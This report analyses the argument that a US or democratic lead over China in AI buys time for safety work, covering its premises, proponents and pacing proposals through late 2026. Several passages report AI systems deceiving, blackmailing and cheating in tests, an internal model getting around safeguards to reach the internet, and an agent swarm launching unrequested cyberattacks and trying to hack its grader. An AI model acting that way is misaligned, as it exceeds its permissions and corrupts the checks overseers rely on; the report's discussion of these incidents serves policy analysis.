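# The argument that a democratic or US lead in AI buys a margin for safety

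## What the argument says and what it assumes

Some national-security writers, AI company leaders and officials in the United States want their country well ahead of China in artificial intelligence for the sake of safety. They reason that the most advanced AI systems may soon be dangerous to everyone, including the people who build them, because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably do what their developers intend. In their view, a country can risk pausing to work on that problem only if it has a comfortable lead over its rivals. Such a lead would give the United States and its democratic allies time for caution when it matters most, and a stronger position in negotiating rules with China.

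Suppose two countries, A and B, are each trying to build an AI system that can do AI research on its own. A is twelve months ahead, meaning that B at its present speed needs twelve months to reach the point where A is today. A's engineers finish such a system, and their tests suggest that it sometimes deceives them. If B were two weeks behind, A would have two weeks to find the cause before B had a similar system, perhaps with the same flaw. With a twelve-month lead, A can stop, examine the system, retrain it, test it again and still be first.

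The lead limits how much A can slow down. If A stops completely, B catches up after twelve months. If A runs at half speed, B catches up after twenty-four months, by which time A has also given up twelve months of progress. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead. A can slow down more if B depends on A's discoveries, because B then has less to copy once A stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of a leading and a following country, similarly finds that a follower that relies little on the leader's discoveries erases the lead faster. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a similar situation with two competing companies. The leading company races to a chosen distance above the level that current safety knowledge can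 handle, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

### The basic terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a possible US government programme to build human-level AI, describes aligning systems smarter than people as an open research problem that may not be solved in the next few years. Misuse is a separate danger, because an obedient system can help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Extra time could go to either problem.

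Frontier companies train the most capable AI models. In the United States they include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek and Moonshot. The national lead is the gap between the best developers in each country, measured in months of progress or as a ratio of computing power.

Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, and American and allied companies make the best ones. Since October 2022, the US government has limited sales to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Most plans for a larger lead depend on these export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to such chips and tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, but Brookings,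 a research institute that sells no models, also finds that Chinese companies work with less compute, and cites weaker domestic chips and scarcer capital as further causes. A follower short of chips can still narrow the gap through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that this process had started across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer. This matters to the argument because faster progress brings the dangerous stage closer and makes a twelve-month lead a much larger gap in capability.

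The rival in this literature is nearly always China. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the two countries, gives the usual reason, that no third country has well-funded, highly talented companies chasing the frontier. In an essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei put China "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" and judged it the country most likely to overtake the United States. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council issued a national plan for AI development. The Cairo Review essay adds that people who worried in 2021 and 2022 about misuse of advanced AI by anyone came to worry mainly about misuse by China. Both pieces describe the focus on China as a mistake that has damaged cooperation on safety.

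### Five premises

To get from "we are ahead" to "we will be safer", a proponent needs five things to be true:

1. The democratic side has a sizeable lead or can get one.
2. The leader can turn months of lead into lower risk.
3. Someone has the authority to spend the lead, which means slowing or stopping capability work while ahead and using the time for safety.
4. Pursuing the lead does not make the rival speed up enough to erase it.
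5. The leader will choose caution when the time comes.

The first premise needs a measure of "lead". Bauschard points out that a country can be ahead in benchmark scores, cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing or everyday adoption, and that different countries may lead in different areas at the same time. The margin of safety depends on the lead in whichever systems are dangerous. American engineers would have less time to check a frontier model if China trained an equally dangerous one sooner, but not if China merely installed AI in twice as many factories as the United States.

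*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that shows how time lowers risk. A developer's safety range is the highest level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its capability frontier is the level it has reached. The developer is safe only while the range is above the frontier. Safety research raises the range and capability research raises the frontier, so a pause helps to the extent that the range keeps rising while the frontier stands still. Estimates of how quickly the range would rise differ enormously. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small takes many years.

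Country A in the picture above acts as a single decision-maker. The United States has several frontier companies, and if they are within weeks of each other, none of them can use a twelve-month national lead to slow down without falling behind its domestic rivals. The third premise therefore requires either a government that can order a slowdown or companies that can agree on one. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, list what an agreement would require: a shared standard for what counts as slower development, a way to check compliance, and a government willing to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind companies that refuse to join.

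The fourth premise concerns the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make a rival feel threatened and respond in kind. Bauschard warns that Chinese leaders could see an overwhelming American lead as a sign that their time to act is running out. The premise allows for some reaction. If the United States widens its lead from six months to twelve and China responds by working one and a half times as fast, a full American stop could last eight months before China drew level, two months longer than before. If China doubles its speed, the stop could last only six months, the same as before the lead widened.

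Even a leader with time, authority and a good research plan may prefer to use its lead to get further ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. One safeguard is a stopping condition, a stated event or measurement at which the leader would slow down or halt. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* makes a similar proposal, that the leaders of a government project should keep the option of abandoning a fast build and prepare the procedures for a pause in advance. The United States faced a comparable choice over the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and 1950.

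The argument requires all five premises to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance of all five would be about one in three. But the premises are not independent. Tighter export controls might make the first premise more likely and the fourth less likely, and a longer lead might reassure a government enough to make caution more likely. A proponent also does not need certainty, because a one-in-three chance of a useful pause is worth having if pursuing the lead does little harm. How much harm it does depends on how much it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems.

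### The lead as bargaining strength

Many proponents also argue that a lead would improve safety by helping the United States reach an agreement with China. The economics writer Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thinks China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. Anthropic likewise expects talks to go best when the United States has a large advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* argues that once it is clear the United States will win, a settlement becomes the best remaining option for China's leaders. The United States would then offer non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

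In this branch of the argument, the United States would not have to slow down alone, but China would have to believe that the US lead is real and lasting, and conclude that a deal is better than racing to catch up or resorting to sabotage. China would also have to trust the United States, as the stronger party, to keep its promises afterwards.

The two uses of a lead compete. A country that slows down for safety work gives up some of its lead before it negotiates with its rival, and if it uses the whole lead this way, the two will be level by then. Keeping the whole lead for negotiation would mean going through the dangerous stage at full speed. A long enough lead could cover both. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei gave the example of using six months of a two-year lead for safety work, which would leave eighteen months, but the same plan would leave only two months of an eight-month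 lead.

The report next describes who makes the argument and how large a lead they want. It then discusses the five premises in order, with the bargaining branch after the fourth.

### Who wins, and how much time there is

The argument about time is easy to confuse with the more familiar claim that democracies should win because the world would be better off under their influence than under the Chinese Communist Party's. American politicians mostly make the second claim. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz on the need to beat China by out-innovating it, and Senator Chuck Schumer on the danger of falling behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". Neither senator mentions time for safety work in the quoted remarks.

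Either claim can be true without the other. If the two front-runners were the United States and Japan, and nobody minded which came first, a close race could still push both to skip safety tests, and a year's lead would still give either country time to run them. If alignment turned out to be easy, so that every developer's systems did exactly as their owners wished, extra months would add nothing to alignment, but it would matter more than ever whose wishes the systems served.

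The claims also imply different conduct for a country that is already ahead. Someone who cares only about who wins has reason to keep going at full speed until the rival cannot catch up. Someone who wants the lead for the time it gives must at some point let it shrink. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises a full-speed doctrine in which states put off regulation until they have an unassailable lead and deal with the risks later. According to the article, the doctrine assumes that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers appreciably, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment destroys. These assumptions differ from the five premises above, since the margin-for-safety argument calls for caution before the most dangerous systems exist rather than after victory.

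The same people often hold both views, sometimes in adjacent sentences. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and then says that developers need to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely. Evidence that Chinese control of AI would be terrible supports his reason for refusing to stop, but it does not show that a lead would make AI development safer.

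### Where things stand in late 2026

American models are ahead, by at least several months according to Anthropic's May estimate. In September the leaders of several AI companies called for pacing, which means deliberately keeping frontier development below its maximum speed without halting it. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking for the tools to pace development. Leicht and Singer report that President Trump showed no interest and that China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", though they expect Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies see similar dangers in their own models. The two governments do talk, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side at an AI dialogue in September. The Center for American Progress urged both delegations to use the dialogue to discuss loss of control and the speed of development.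 Amodei has since welcomed White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

So far, companies have done the actual slowing. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier-advancing model in research on its successors. He also delayed the first stage of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees are moving from capability teams to safety-related projects.

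Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to worries about China as the claim that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he agrees with it. Lifland replies that the lead is far shorter than the slowdown that safety requires. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. If China's leaders refused a deal and seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as possible without losing to them, a fallback that still relies on the lead.

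## Who makes the argument and in what form

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest early statement of the argument in June 2024. Amodei has written about a democratic lead repeatedly since October 2024, and Anthropic published a policy paper on the subject in May 2026. They all want democracies ahead, but for different reasons. Gaining time for safety work is a central reason in some of these texts, a minor one in others, and absent from a few.

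### A lead as room for error

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast recursive self-improvement that ends in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He expects engineers to meet new problems of trust and control along the way, and he proposes to "cash in" part of the American lead when these problems arise. Developers might hold back for six months in the middle of the explosion to make surer that their systems are safe. Or they might keep going but move a large share of their compute from capability work to alignment research.

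Aschenbrenner thinks a country with only a narrow lead could not be cautious, because fear of its rival's intelligence explosion would drive it through its own at full speed. Even if he is right, it does not follow that a country with a comfortable lead would be cautious, and he gives no example of one that slowed down.

Aschenbrenner's most detailed evidence concerns military power. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that even a few months might be enough. If he is right, a government has strong reasons to want the lead and equally strong reasons not to use it to slow down, because a six-month delay could decide who dominates the world.

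Aschenbrenner is less sure of the lead than later proponents are. He expected American algorithms to become as valuable as having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he thought security at American companies was so poor that China could steal them. He also thought China could build enough computing power. By his estimate, Huawei's chips gave two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's, which a determined state could afford, and in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Much of his practical advice is therefore about tightening the companies' security.

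He treats China's reaction as inevitable. Chinese leaders will make an all-out effort, he argues, once they see software engineering being automated, AI revenue exploding and companies building trillion-dollar clusters. But these are mostly products of the American build-up, so in his own account the American effort helps prompt the Chinese one. The next essay in his series predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, which would give a single body the authority to slow down.

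### A lead as power

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared four months later. It describes the good that could come from "powerful AI", his term for systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #86* that the essay describes a world in which people have already solved control and alignment. That world would not need a lead to make time for alignment work, but Amodei still wants democracies to have one because authoritarian states with better AI could overpower them and repress their own citizens.

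His plan is the entente strategy, named after the word for an understanding between allied states. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the central passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critique that calls the plan a "suicide race". It has five steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its own supply of chips and chipmaking equipment and builds more capable AI quickly.
2. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to the same chips and equipment.
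3. It uses its better AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
4. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to countries that support its efforts to promote democracy.
5. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

The first step is to go fast, and no member of the coalition slows down at any later step. Amodei says that even a temporary advantage would be enough, because democracies may be able to make it durable. His main historical comparison is Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Richard North's *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* (2025) calls that programme a damp squib, because nuclear medicine spread but the nuclear stand-off remained. The comparison supports the fourth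 step, that countries will accept technology with conditions attached, but it only weakly supports the fifth, because the Soviet Union did not give up competing in exchange for reactors.

Under the entente strategy, Amodei expects an isolated adversary facing a superior force to take the deal eventually. But cutting off its supplies and building superior weapons could create a security dilemma, and the adversary might redouble its efforts first.

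Tegmark writes that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, also calls this strategy the "entente". This claim probably comes from a footnote in Amodei's essay, which refers to a forthcoming RAND paper with that title. No such paper seems to have appeared, and RAND's published work does not endorse the strategy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six archetypal strategies and ends with steps that make sense whichever one a government prefers. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) say explicitly that their strategy is not for winning the race or restricting the pace of progress. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops.

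In January 2025 Amodei argued twice for tighter chip controls. He wrote the first article, in the *Wall Street Journal*, with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration. The second, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, followed the release of a Chinese model that came close to American ones in some respects at lower cost. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost everyone at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the outcome would then depend on whether China could get those chips.

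Amodei argues that if China could get enough AI chips, the result would be a "bipolar world". Hugging Face's *Why we (don't) need export control* reproduces his reasoning that parity in AI might not last, because China has a larger industrial base and could put more talent and money into military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most advanced AI systems, at least for a while. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes him as adding that recursive self-improvement might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

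This argument supports the first premise, that a sizeable lead is possible. It also suggests a use for the lead that competes with caution. If a lead grows because AI improves AI, the leader makes it permanent by continuing to build, and a pause interrupts that process. In the interview with ChinaTalk the following month, Amodei still described part of a lead as time that democracies could use for safety.

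### Both reasons together

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei lists the danger from AI itself alongside the danger from rivals. He asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. They might have hostile aims of their own. If they were obedient, terrorists could use them to cause destruction, or a dictator or a company could use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for it to stay stable.

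These fears call for different speeds of AI development, and Amodei's compromise is to slow foreign dictators down. He considers a halt, or even a substantial slowdown, untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. But he thinks chip controls could hold those countries back for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully while still finishing first. Common rules would keep companies within democracies from racing one another. This is a nearly complete version of the margin-for-safety argument, and it includes an answer to who could use the lead.

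The compromise fits Amodei's view of how dangerous AI is. He reports that models in tests have deceived, blackmailed and cheated, and he compares training them to growing something rather than building it. But he rejects the idea that theory alone shows AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people. A few years would probably seem too short to someone who expected disaster by default, and unnecessary to someone who thought the risk negligible. He would support much stronger action given stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger, but he doesn't say in advance what that evidence would be.

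Anthropic's *2028* paper, published in May 2026, puts less emphasis on safety. It begins with repression and military power, and only later discusses the threat a close race poses to responsible development, followed by talks with Chinese experts on safety. The paper compares two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States has tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from distilling its models, and its lead is large and still growing. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces.

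In the good scenario, the lead provides "breathing room" for setting rules and norms. Anthropic does not propose that anyone use the lead to slow down. It also objects to the word "race", arguing that the contest has no finish line after which one side has won for good. That may well be correct, but it leaves no obvious moment when a leader could feel secure enough to slow down.

The paper gives a small example of how a lead of a few months can reduce risk. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as their monthly average for 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had trained such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.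 But the example concerns misuse, where the work is finding and fixing known kinds of flaw, so it provides little evidence about whether a few months would be enough to make a much more capable system trustworthy.

Anthropic also answers the worry that export controls will push China to build its own chip industry faster. It points out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls and have not closed the gap. This answer does not cover espionage, military pressure or a crash programme by the Chinese state, any of which could erase a lead without better Chinese chips.

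Amodei discusses the lead and safety in separate chapters of *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). He argues for the lead on grounds of power. He says a country with 100 million artificial geniuses could assign 10 million to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons research, and he compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The coalition he proposes resembles the 2024 entente, with more detailed terms. Members would share chips, defend one another, coordinate on AI risks and renounce AI-powered repression, and countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting the same standards.

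The safety chapter proposes that qualified outside testers check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The US government could then block a model's release. This power would partly meet the third premise, although a developer could still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. Amodei does not say that the lead leaves room for these rules. He made that connection again in the autumn, in his two essays on pacing.

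The argument's emphasis on safety has therefore risen and fallen rather than grown steadily. This may be partly due to audience, since the pieces that ask officials for particular policies mostly focus on Chinese power. The table numbers the five premises as before: a sizeable lead (1), time that lowers risk (2), authority to use that time (3), a rival who does not erase the lead (4), and a leader who chooses caution (5).

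| Text | Place of safety in the case for a lead | Premises argued for | Premises assumed or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Central, beside military power | 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5 |
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Absent | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, January 2025 | Absent | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | One of two main reasons | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
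| Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | One reason among several | 1, parts of 2 and 4 | 3, 5 |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Separate from the lead | 1, part of 3 | 2, 4, 5 |

Every text argues that a lead is possible, and none argues that a leader would actually choose caution.

### Why a close race looks worse to them

The proponents' best case begins with the premise that when a rival is close behind, being cautious can mean losing the lead. Anthropic expects this pressure to push companies in both countries to release models without prudent checks, and governments to hold back safety rules for fear of falling behind.

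In a close race, one side's caution can also make the outcome more dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues that a rival willing to take fewer precautions could go through the intelligence explosion faster and come out ahead. The less careful country would then be in the lead during the most dangerous stage. A country with a comfortable lead could take precautions without being overtaken.

How much this matters depends on how careless the rival is. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards), compared with 8 percent for American models. The test measures protection against misuse, not alignment.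 The Chinese companies also released these models while they were behind, so a longer American lead would not obviously make them more careful.

Aschenbrenner adds a military reason. He argues that two countries developing radically new weapons at the same time would keep upsetting the balance that deters each from attacking, and that either might try to disable the other's data centres before falling permanently behind. A wide lead would only partly reduce these risks. He concedes that the losing side might attempt sabotage as a last resort, which is one of his reasons for proposing to offer China a settlement once the outcome is clear.

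### Why they do not expect a deal first

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of avoiding a dangerous race through a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasons that governments will take the dangers seriously only when they understand how powerful AI is. By then they will also understand that being months behind could mean being behind permanently, which would give them a reason to cheat on a treaty.

Aschenbrenner explains the difficulty of an AI treaty by comparing two kinds of arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each, so either side would have gained almost nothing by secretly building another hundred. If both had disarmed completely, a secret hundred would have been decisive. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble complete disarmament, because a country that broke out of it could start an intelligence explosion and within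 months be too far ahead to catch. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that he sees no way to enforce such an agreement or to persuade authoritarian governments to stop. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts now, though it thinks they will go better from a large lead.

Aschenbrenner's reasoning is strongest if cheating is hard to detect. If inspectors could spot a forbidden training run within days, the cheater would gain only days before the other side could resume its own work. He limits the claim to the early phase around superintelligence and to a tight race, and he concludes that the chances of a good enough treaty are slim but not zero.

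His positive example is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build weapons. He calls leading and then enforcing safety norms the only path shown to work. But the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, and Washington and Moscow drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together in the 1960s, when the Soviet Union already had thousands of warheads. Both wanted to keep the weapons from everyone else. The precedent shows that powerful countries can impose limits on weaker ones, which is easier than getting a near-equal to accept limits on itself.

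## How large a lead proponents ask for and when they would slow down

Proponents who put a number on the lead usually ask for one to two years. Aschenbrenner thinks the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could easily decide whether superintelligence goes well, and he sees no margin for safety with only two months. His example of caution is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. If China kept to its present speed, that delay would reduce a two-year US lead to eighteen months, but would leave the US four months behind if it had started only two months ahead.

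Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. It bases this figure on what tighter export controls and action against distillation could achieve, not on an estimate of how long the necessary safety work would take. The lead might therefore be longer than the United States needs for that work, or much too short.

### Time and political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, starts from how much governments and companies are willing to do. In an October 2025 post he ranked four plans, from most to least political will:

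- Plan A requires a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race and allows a long slowdown, for example ten years.
- Plan B has no such agreement, but the US government makes extra lead time for American companies a top national security priority. This leaves one to three years for reducing the risk from misaligned AI.
- Plan C relies on the leading company, which is two to nine months ahead of less careful competitors and willing to spend much of that lead on safety.
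- Plan D applies when the leading company will not give up much of its lead, and a small group of concerned employees does what it can.

Plan B is closest to the argument about a national lead. Plans C and D show that a long lead helps only if the company is willing to use it for safety. A company nine months ahead under Plan D has more time than a company two months ahead under Plan C, but may devote less of it to safety.

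Greenblatt also co-wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 that recommends a detailed Plan A of its own. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. *AI 2040* estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability. In the mid-2030s, they would pause at the level of the most gifted humans and have AI systems of that level work on alignment, inside data centres the systems could not escape.

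The pause would end once people were very confident that the systems were aligned, which the authors guess could happen around 2040. The pause could not last indefinitely. Arms control agreements tend to break down; the Iran nuclear deal, for example, barely lasted two years. A country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build a dangerous system in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let people train such systems on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

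The United States loses its lead under this plan because dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. The AI Futures Project does not expect whoever is ahead to have much of a lead, or to slow down alone to reduce the risk of extinction. If that is right, the first and fifth premises of the margin-for-safety argument fail.

The AI Futures Project's Plan B depends on a lead. Lifland favours it as a fallback if talks with China fail. The United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing the race, while also trying to slow China down. This requires a good estimate of how close China is. If American officials overestimated their lead, they could lose the race, and if they underestimated it, they would give up time they could have used for safety. The project sketched Plan B only briefly and left its ending open.

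### What changed Amodei's mind

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) describes it as a change from Amodei's position in January. Amodei's stated reasons for the change are the recent acceleration from recursive self-improvement and an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

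In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) launched unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves so that the group would succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wants every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

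In January Amodei had not defined what evidence would justify stronger action. The incident counted as such evidence only in hindsight. Amodei says people could easily dismiss it because it hurt nobody, cost little and might look like one company's failure. A less worried executive could have continued as before, given the same facts.

### Three steps and an extra year or two

The essay proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

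1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training methods are sound. Banking has a precedent in supervisors who work inside banks.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination faces legal obstacles and needs government support.
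3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. This step would let outsiders see whether a company that promised to slow down had done so, though it gains no time by itself. Puel calls Anthropic's move the first unilateral commitment of its kind by an AI company, though a modest one.

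Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when people first proposed one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, so he now expects an extra year or two of alignment work to help a great deal if it comes before models reach critical levels of capability.

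Amodei does not say how large a lead this would take. If China did not slow down, a delay of one to two years would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028. He writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but if only companies in democracies slow down, they can keep their places relative to one another while China gains on all of them. The lead would survive only if China slowed too, either by agreement or because export controls held it back by as much.

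Another difficulty is who should set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public. Amodei's second step already involved governments, and his next essay gave them a larger role.

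### Part 2 and the waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared on 30 November, outlines a possible law on frontier AI with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test and audit frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
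4. A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
5. Developers pace the frontier.

Amodei would also let the government block a model's release, training or use inside the company through a defined administrative process. His June proposal covered only release.

For the fifth principle, Amodei sees promise in blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research. A cap would be easier to apply, because counting chips does not require judging whether a model is safe.

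The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He wants a rule that allows routine uses, such as writing code to filter training data, but takes effect well short of full self-improvement.

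A company's researchers could keep working with the previous model during a waiting period. Gould and Bostock (2026) conclude in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that Amodei's pacing proposals would not gain the year or two he hoped for in September.

Anthropic is testing the same kind of rule on itself, with a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the delay could grow over time. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that, besides delaying its next training run, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security work can keep up.

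The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the trial hopelessly inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had likened Amodei's September plan to slowing to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) raises the 50 to 85. He supposes that only six more generations of Anthropic's models might separate full self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

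In the same essay, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He does not say what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion. If Anthropic stopped but its American competitors carried on, the United States could keep most of its lead without having gained any time for safety.

### The answers side by side

The table shows how large a lead each proposal requires, what starts the slowdown, who decides, how long it lasts and what ends it. "Not stated" means the proposal does not specify that item.

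| Proposal | Lead | Trigger | Who decides | Duration | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's delay, 2024 | Nearer two years than two months | "Critical moments" in the intelligence explosion | Not stated; he expects a government project | Six months, as an example | Not stated |
| Anthropic's *2028*, May 2026 | 12–24 months | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
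| Greenblatt's Plan B, 2025 | Enough for the safety work | Government makes lead time a top priority | US government and companies | 1–3 years | The available time runs out |
| Greenblatt's Plan C, 2025 | 2–9 months, held by a company | Leading company is willing to spend its lead | The company | Much of its lead | The available time runs out |
| Plan A in *AI 2040*, July 2026 | None needed | A US–China deal, then a shared capability ceiling | Both governments | About ten years in all | High confidence in alignment |
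| Plan B in *AI 2040*, July 2026 | Not stated | Failed talks with China | US government | As long as the United States can stay ahead | China comes too close |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Not stated | Faster self-improvement and the OpenAI incident | Companies, then governments | An extra year or two, as a hope | Not stated |
| Waiting period in *Part 2*, November 2026 | Not stated | A significantly more capable frontier model | A government agency | 60–90 days, or longer | The period expires |
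| Anthropic's trial, November 2026 | Not stated | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | 14 days | The period expires |
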